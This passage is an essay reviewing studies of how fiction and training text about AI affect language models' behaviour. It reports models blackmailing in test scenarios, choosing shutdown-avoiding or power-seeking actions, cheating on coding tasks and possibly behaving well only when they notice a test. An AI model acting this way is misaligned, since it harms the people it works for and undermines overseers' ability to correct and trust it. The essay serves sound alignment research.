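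Post-training probably also played a part. A quarter of GPT-4's stories have a same-sex couple, compared with 7.3% of the human-written ones, and Beguš infers that OpenAI had trained the model to be more egalitarian. Similar training could have made the artificial humans nicer. Researchers would have to give the same opening to a model without post-training to separate this influence from that of the pretraining text.

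Her comparison is evidence about the characters these chatbots write in a love story, but much weaker evidence about how a chatbot behaves when it acts as an AI, because a model can write a gentle android on request and still resort to blackmail in a safety test.

### Stories by newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover more models and a wider range of stories, but they concentrate on style and plot. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) compared short stories by eight models from four families with stories by people, scoring the characters on eight features such as complexity and whether they change. The models' characters were more stylised, changed more during the story and more often reached a definite conclusion, while most of the human writers' characters ended with something unresolved.

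Other researchers found the same tidiness in AI fiction. In *StoryScope* (2026), AI-written stories scored roughly 20% higher than human ones on a five-point scale of open moralising and more often ended in understanding or acceptance. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) reports that stories by gpt-4o-mini, another OpenAI model, are much alike and tend towards stability.

These habits fit the contented couples in Beguš's GPT stories, but they don't show whether the machines in newer models' stories are kinder than those in human fiction. A story can reach a neat, moral ending by reconciling people with a robot or by destroying it. None of the eight features in *CASPER in the Machine* describes a character's attitude toward others. Beguš's comparison is therefore still the best evidence that models write kinder machines than people do, but it covers only love stories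 by models from 2023 and 2024.

The motives of AI characters in model-written stories might be hard to count even if someone tried. In a University of California article by Pohl, Beguš describes the models' characters as "flat, generic and unmotivated". A coder can't tell whether a machine is cruel or vengeful if the story gives the machine no reason for its actions.

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, asked models for decisions instead of stories. They took moments from 824 science fiction works when an AI or robot makes an important choice, and turned them into 9,056 questions about what the machine should do. Without special instructions, a model's answers agreed with human values 79.4% of the time. With a written set of principles (a "constitution"), agreement rose to 95.8%. With prompts designed to push the model toward bad choices, agreement was 23.3% without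 a constitution and 92.3% with one.

The instructions therefore changed the answers a great deal, even though the questions were based on the same stories. But the test is a questionnaire, and a model that knows what a robot ought to do may still act differently when it has a task to finish and tools to use.

### Training models on different text about AI

Researchers can test whether text about AI affects a model's behaviour by training models on data that differ only in that text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to test Turner's idea that predictions of bad AI behaviour help cause it. Their models are very small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called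 midtraining. One complete run cost about $35,000.

Tice and colleagues tested whether a model predicts that an AI will be aligned, meaning it acts as its developers intend, or misaligned. Misaligned actions include deceiving people, seeking power, avoiding shutdown, flattering a user and deliberately doing poor work, so a misaligned AI in this sense need not be hostile.

To find the existing text about AI, the team wrote a list of search terms. They flagged any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models". They also flagged documents that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous".

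The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text, about 46.5 billion tokens, and 7.88% of the midtraining text. Few measurements exist of how much of a real training corpus mentions AI, and this one is probably too high, because the team accepted many false positives in order to miss as little as possible. They labelled 529 documents by hand and adjusted the list until it caught all 230 in which AIs or other intelligent beings come into conflict with people.

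They did not report how many of the flagged documents were really about AI. "Transformer" was on the list because it names a kind of neural network, but the word also means a device on a power line. One flagged document is a news report about a university discussion of military ethics, and another is a podcast transcript that speculates about war between humans and a second intelligent species.

The 9.30% is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of text about AI. The weighting calculation in the previous section requires the share of text in which an AI is hostile, which this count doesn't measure. The team also didn't separate fiction from technical writing and news, so we can't tell from their count how much of the text comes from stories.

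### Four versions of one model

Tice and colleagues trained four main versions:

- The ordinary version learned from the text as it was.
- The filtered version learned from text without the flagged documents, which the team replaced with other documents from the same corpus.
- The misaligned-documents version learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of new text in which AIs misbehave.
- The aligned-documents version learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of new text in which AIs behave well.

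Other language models wrote the new text, about 15 million documents in the form of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries. Each describes an AI in a difficult situation and explains why it chose one action over another.

The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, an AI designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the questions from essays, interviews and a textbook on AI safety. The new documents cover the situations in the 2,671 questions from the essays and interviews. The team wrote no documents for the 1,503 textbook questions, to check whether any effect carried over to unfamiliar situations.

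All four versions then had the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The figures after post-training come from tests in which the model was told to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

| Version | Before: matched questions | Before: textbook questions | After: matched questions | After: textbook questions |
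|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Misaligned documents | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Aligned documents | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Before post-training, the filtered version made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one, which suggests that ordinary text about AI leads a model to predict worse behaviour from an AI. The aligned documents had a much larger effect, although they contained only about a ninth as much text as the filter removed. The amount of text is therefore a poor guide to its influence. A short document that explains what an AI does in a given situation, and why, may matter more than many pages that mention robots in passing.

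A model that guesses between the two options scores about 50%, and so does one that always picks the first option, because the team asked each question with the options in both orders. The ordinary model's 45% therefore doesn't mean that it expects AIs to misbehave nearly half the time. It also had the strongest tendency to favour one position, so some of its misaligned choices probably come from confusion. The same may be true of the misaligned-documents version. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the 9%, because a confused model would not choose the aligned action nine times out of ten.

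### Effects after post-training

Post-training lowered the misalignment rate of most versions, but the version trained on aligned documents still had the lowest rate. This is evidence that pretraining text can still affect a model after post-training. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size trained without these documents, scored 8% on the matched questions under the same instruction, so a model can reach a similar rate in other ways.

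After post-training, the model trained on extra text about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model (21% against 34%), which goes against the simple version of Turner's worry. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train not to behave that way. This would support what Turner told critics, that he doesn't want to keep models ignorant.

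Timing also mattered. Adding the misaligned documents only during midtraining led the model to choose the misaligned action 67% of the time before post-training and 42% afterwards, worse than the ordinary version. Adding aligned documents only in the last 1% of training took about a tenth of the new text and brought the rate down to about 1% before post-training and 9% afterwards. Even an exact count of hostile machines in a corpus would therefore leave out something that matters, the order in which the model learned from the text.

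An earlier version of the experiment, which the team posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 as *Alignment Pretraining*, had a different result. After post-training, the model trained with misaligned documents was still worse than the ordinary model. Without an instruction to be a good assistant, it chose the misaligned action 60% of the time, against 46% for the ordinary model. In the revised paper, the comparable figures are 27% for the model trained with misaligned documents and 35% for the ordinary one. The earlier experiment used about 560,000 new documents instead of 15 million, and added its aligned documents to filtered text.

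The two versions also differ on whether the effects of post-training last. In the earlier one, more training on harmless tasks, such as programming, pushed the ordinary and misaligned-documents models back toward their rates before post-training. In the revised one, the rates stayed where post-training had left them. Because of the cost, the team trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between repeated runs.

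A reader on LessWrong thought the aligned documents might have had a large effect because they resembled the test questions. The textbook questions partly answer this, since the rate on them fell from 40% to 6% without any matching documents. But they cover the same kinds of risk in the same format, and the same model wrote them. The test is also a poor measure of how a model would act, because choosing an option in a single question doesn't require it to plan, use tools or keep a secret. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size couldn't manage more realistic tests.

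When the team trained the finished models on bad medical, risky financial or reckless sports advice, all versions, including those trained on the aligned documents, began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. O'Brien, a co-author of the paper, reports modestly positive early results from a follow-up that gives models an explanation for bad behaviour they encounter in training.

### Long stories compared with short documents

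The main experiment can't show whether fiction had any effect of its own, because the new documents mix science fiction with papers and news. Tice and colleagues tested long stories separately. In one batch, they added a kind AI to out-of-copyright books, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, steadfast AI companion. In another, 28,872 stories feature a virtuous being with an invented name, and the team later told the model to play that being.

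Both batches worked much less well than the short documents. The team calls these results negative, although the model trained on stories about the invented being was somewhat less misaligned than the ordinary model when playing that being. In a reply on LessWrong, a member of the team estimated that the long stories contain perhaps a twentieth as much direct description of how the being should behave as the short documents do. Most of a story's words go to plot, scenery and other characters. The stories also seldom involve the high-stakes choices in the test, and such a small model may not be able to apply lessons from the stories to those choices.

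This is a reason to be cautious about how much novels influence models. Huck Finn's AI friend and the robot butlers in most science fiction have little in common with an AI that designs its successor. If the results apply to larger models, a film summary in which a computer resists shutdown could influence a model more in a shutdown scene than a whole novel about a kind household robot. But the experiment used only long stories about kind beings, so it doesn't show how a model would respond to long stories about hostile ones.

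Real novels can still teach a model about characters. *Generative AI & Fictionality* compares versions of BERT, an early language model, trained with and without novels. The passages in other novels where the added fiction helped most were mainly about characters' relationships and intentions. The study covered characters in general, so it doesn't show whether novels also teach a model what to expect of machines.

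### A partial replication at OpenAI

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same idea on a more capable model, similar to the company's o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, the team trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents and another on the same number of misaligned ones. A third copy had no extra documents. All three then went through training in mathematics, programming and reasoning. The team left out safety training because it could have hidden the documents' effect.

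On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the model with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. All three models chose the aligned action far more often than in the original experiment, and the gaps between them were smaller. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions.

The ranking did not hold in more realistic tests. In conversations, the models with aligned and misaligned documents mostly behaved alike. On a set of prompts about human well-being, the model with misaligned documents did better than the one with aligned documents. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, no version was consistently better.

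A blackmail scenario was the only chat test in which the model trained on aligned documents clearly did better than the one trained on misaligned documents. Both did better than the model trained on neither, so text about misbehaving AIs does not seem to be enough to make a model blackmail people. The OpenAI team suggest that documents of either kind may draw the model's attention to good and bad AI behaviour, which helps it learn better behaviour from later training.

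This seriously challenges the claim that documents about AI shape conduct in general. It doesn't refute the original finding, because the team used about 340 million tokens of new text, far less than the 5.5 billion in each of Tice and colleagues' main versions, and added it only after pretraining. The team also points out that either kind of document might make a model better at noticing a test, so that it behaves well during the test without having changed much.

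### Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs

Anthropic's experiments, which Kutasov and colleagues describe, come closest to testing how fiction affects a commercial chatbot. They attributed the blackmail in their tests to a gap in safety training, after considering whether safety training had rewarded such behaviour by mistake or training for other abilities had caused bad side effects.

To test whether the model had filled the gap with expectations from its pretraining text, they had a pretrained model write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the chatbot should think and behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat transcripts, and compared it with a model trained only on the transcripts. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less.

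In the best-known result, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This drop can't all be attributed to the stories, because the constitution documents were a large part of the mixture. In another comparison, Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to the documents they were already using, and the rates of blackmail and similar misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

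Many of those 12,000 stories show an AI in difficult but ordinary conversations. It sets boundaries, copes with criticism of itself and stays calm, and the stories describe its thoughts as it does so. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether these psychological skills matter or whether any stories about kind AIs would work just as well. They found that the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

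Stories about kind AIs seem to have worked better for Anthropic than for Tice and colleagues, possibly because Anthropic's model was much larger or because its stories included the AI's reasons. The tests also differed. Tice and colleagues had models choose between two written options, while Anthropic measured what a model does when it acts on its own in an invented company, which is closer to actual conduct.

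Training without fiction worked at least as well in some of Anthropic's other experiments. Training on examples in which the model refused to misbehave in similar tests lowered its average rate of misbehavior across tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%. When the model also explained its ethical reasons in the examples, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, also lowered it to about 3%. These averages can't be compared directly with the 65% and 19% above, which are for blackmail alone.

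Training without any stories also reduced the misbehaviour, which further weakens the inference that science fiction caused the problem. A direct test would compare two models with the same safety training, one of which never saw science fiction. Tice and colleagues came closest with their filtered version, but they removed research, news and everything else about AI along with the fiction.

Kutasov and colleagues reject the idea that training for other abilities caused the blackmail, partly because behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning. To test whether the benefits of the new documents would last, however, they used tasks aimed at preventing harm. Such tasks are weak evidence about the effect of tasks that reward a model for succeeding by any means, which the AI Futures Project considers the greater danger.

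Anthropic also changed its chatbots in several ways at once, so the drop in their blackmail rate doesn't measure the effect of the stories. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company as saying that its models have not blackmailed anyone in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5, while earlier ones sometimes did so up to 96% of the time. But Haiku 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic trained on situations very similar to the test. The other, Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved more than later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic also added more varied instructions and tool descriptions to its safety training, which made a small but significant difference in an experiment.

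### Cruel, vengeful and indifferent machines

None of these experiments varied the mix of cruel, vengeful, indifferent and benevolent machines. Tice and colleagues varied whether AIs behaved in aligned or misaligned ways, and the misaligned option in their questions always benefits the AI, such as by keeping it running or giving it more resources. Their misaligned documents are therefore mainly about AIs that do harm as a means to an end. Nobody in these experiments trained a model on text about machines like AM, who torments people because he hates them, or about androids who punish their owners for abuse.

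Tice and colleagues also used a personality questionnaire, which is the closest thing to a test of cruelty or revenge. In one question, an AI has to say whether it is acceptable to ruin someone's business as payback. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned documents scored lower than the ordinary one on psychopathy and on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people. Post-training removed most of the difference. The questionnaire measures the advice an AI gives to a vengeful person, so it doesn't show whether the AI would take revenge itself.

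A suitable experiment would train otherwise identical models on different sets of equally long stories, with machines that are cruel in one set, vengeful in another, indifferent in a third and benevolent in a fourth. Other sets could mix the four attitudes in different proportions, including those from the counts of films. The tests would also have to distinguish the motives. To test for vengefulness, researchers could compare how a model treats a user who has wronged it with how it treats one who hasn't. To test for indifference, they could give it a goal that it can reach faster by harming a bystander, then remove the advantage and see whether the harm stops. A cruel model would continue to do harm even when it gained nothing from it and had nothing to avenge.
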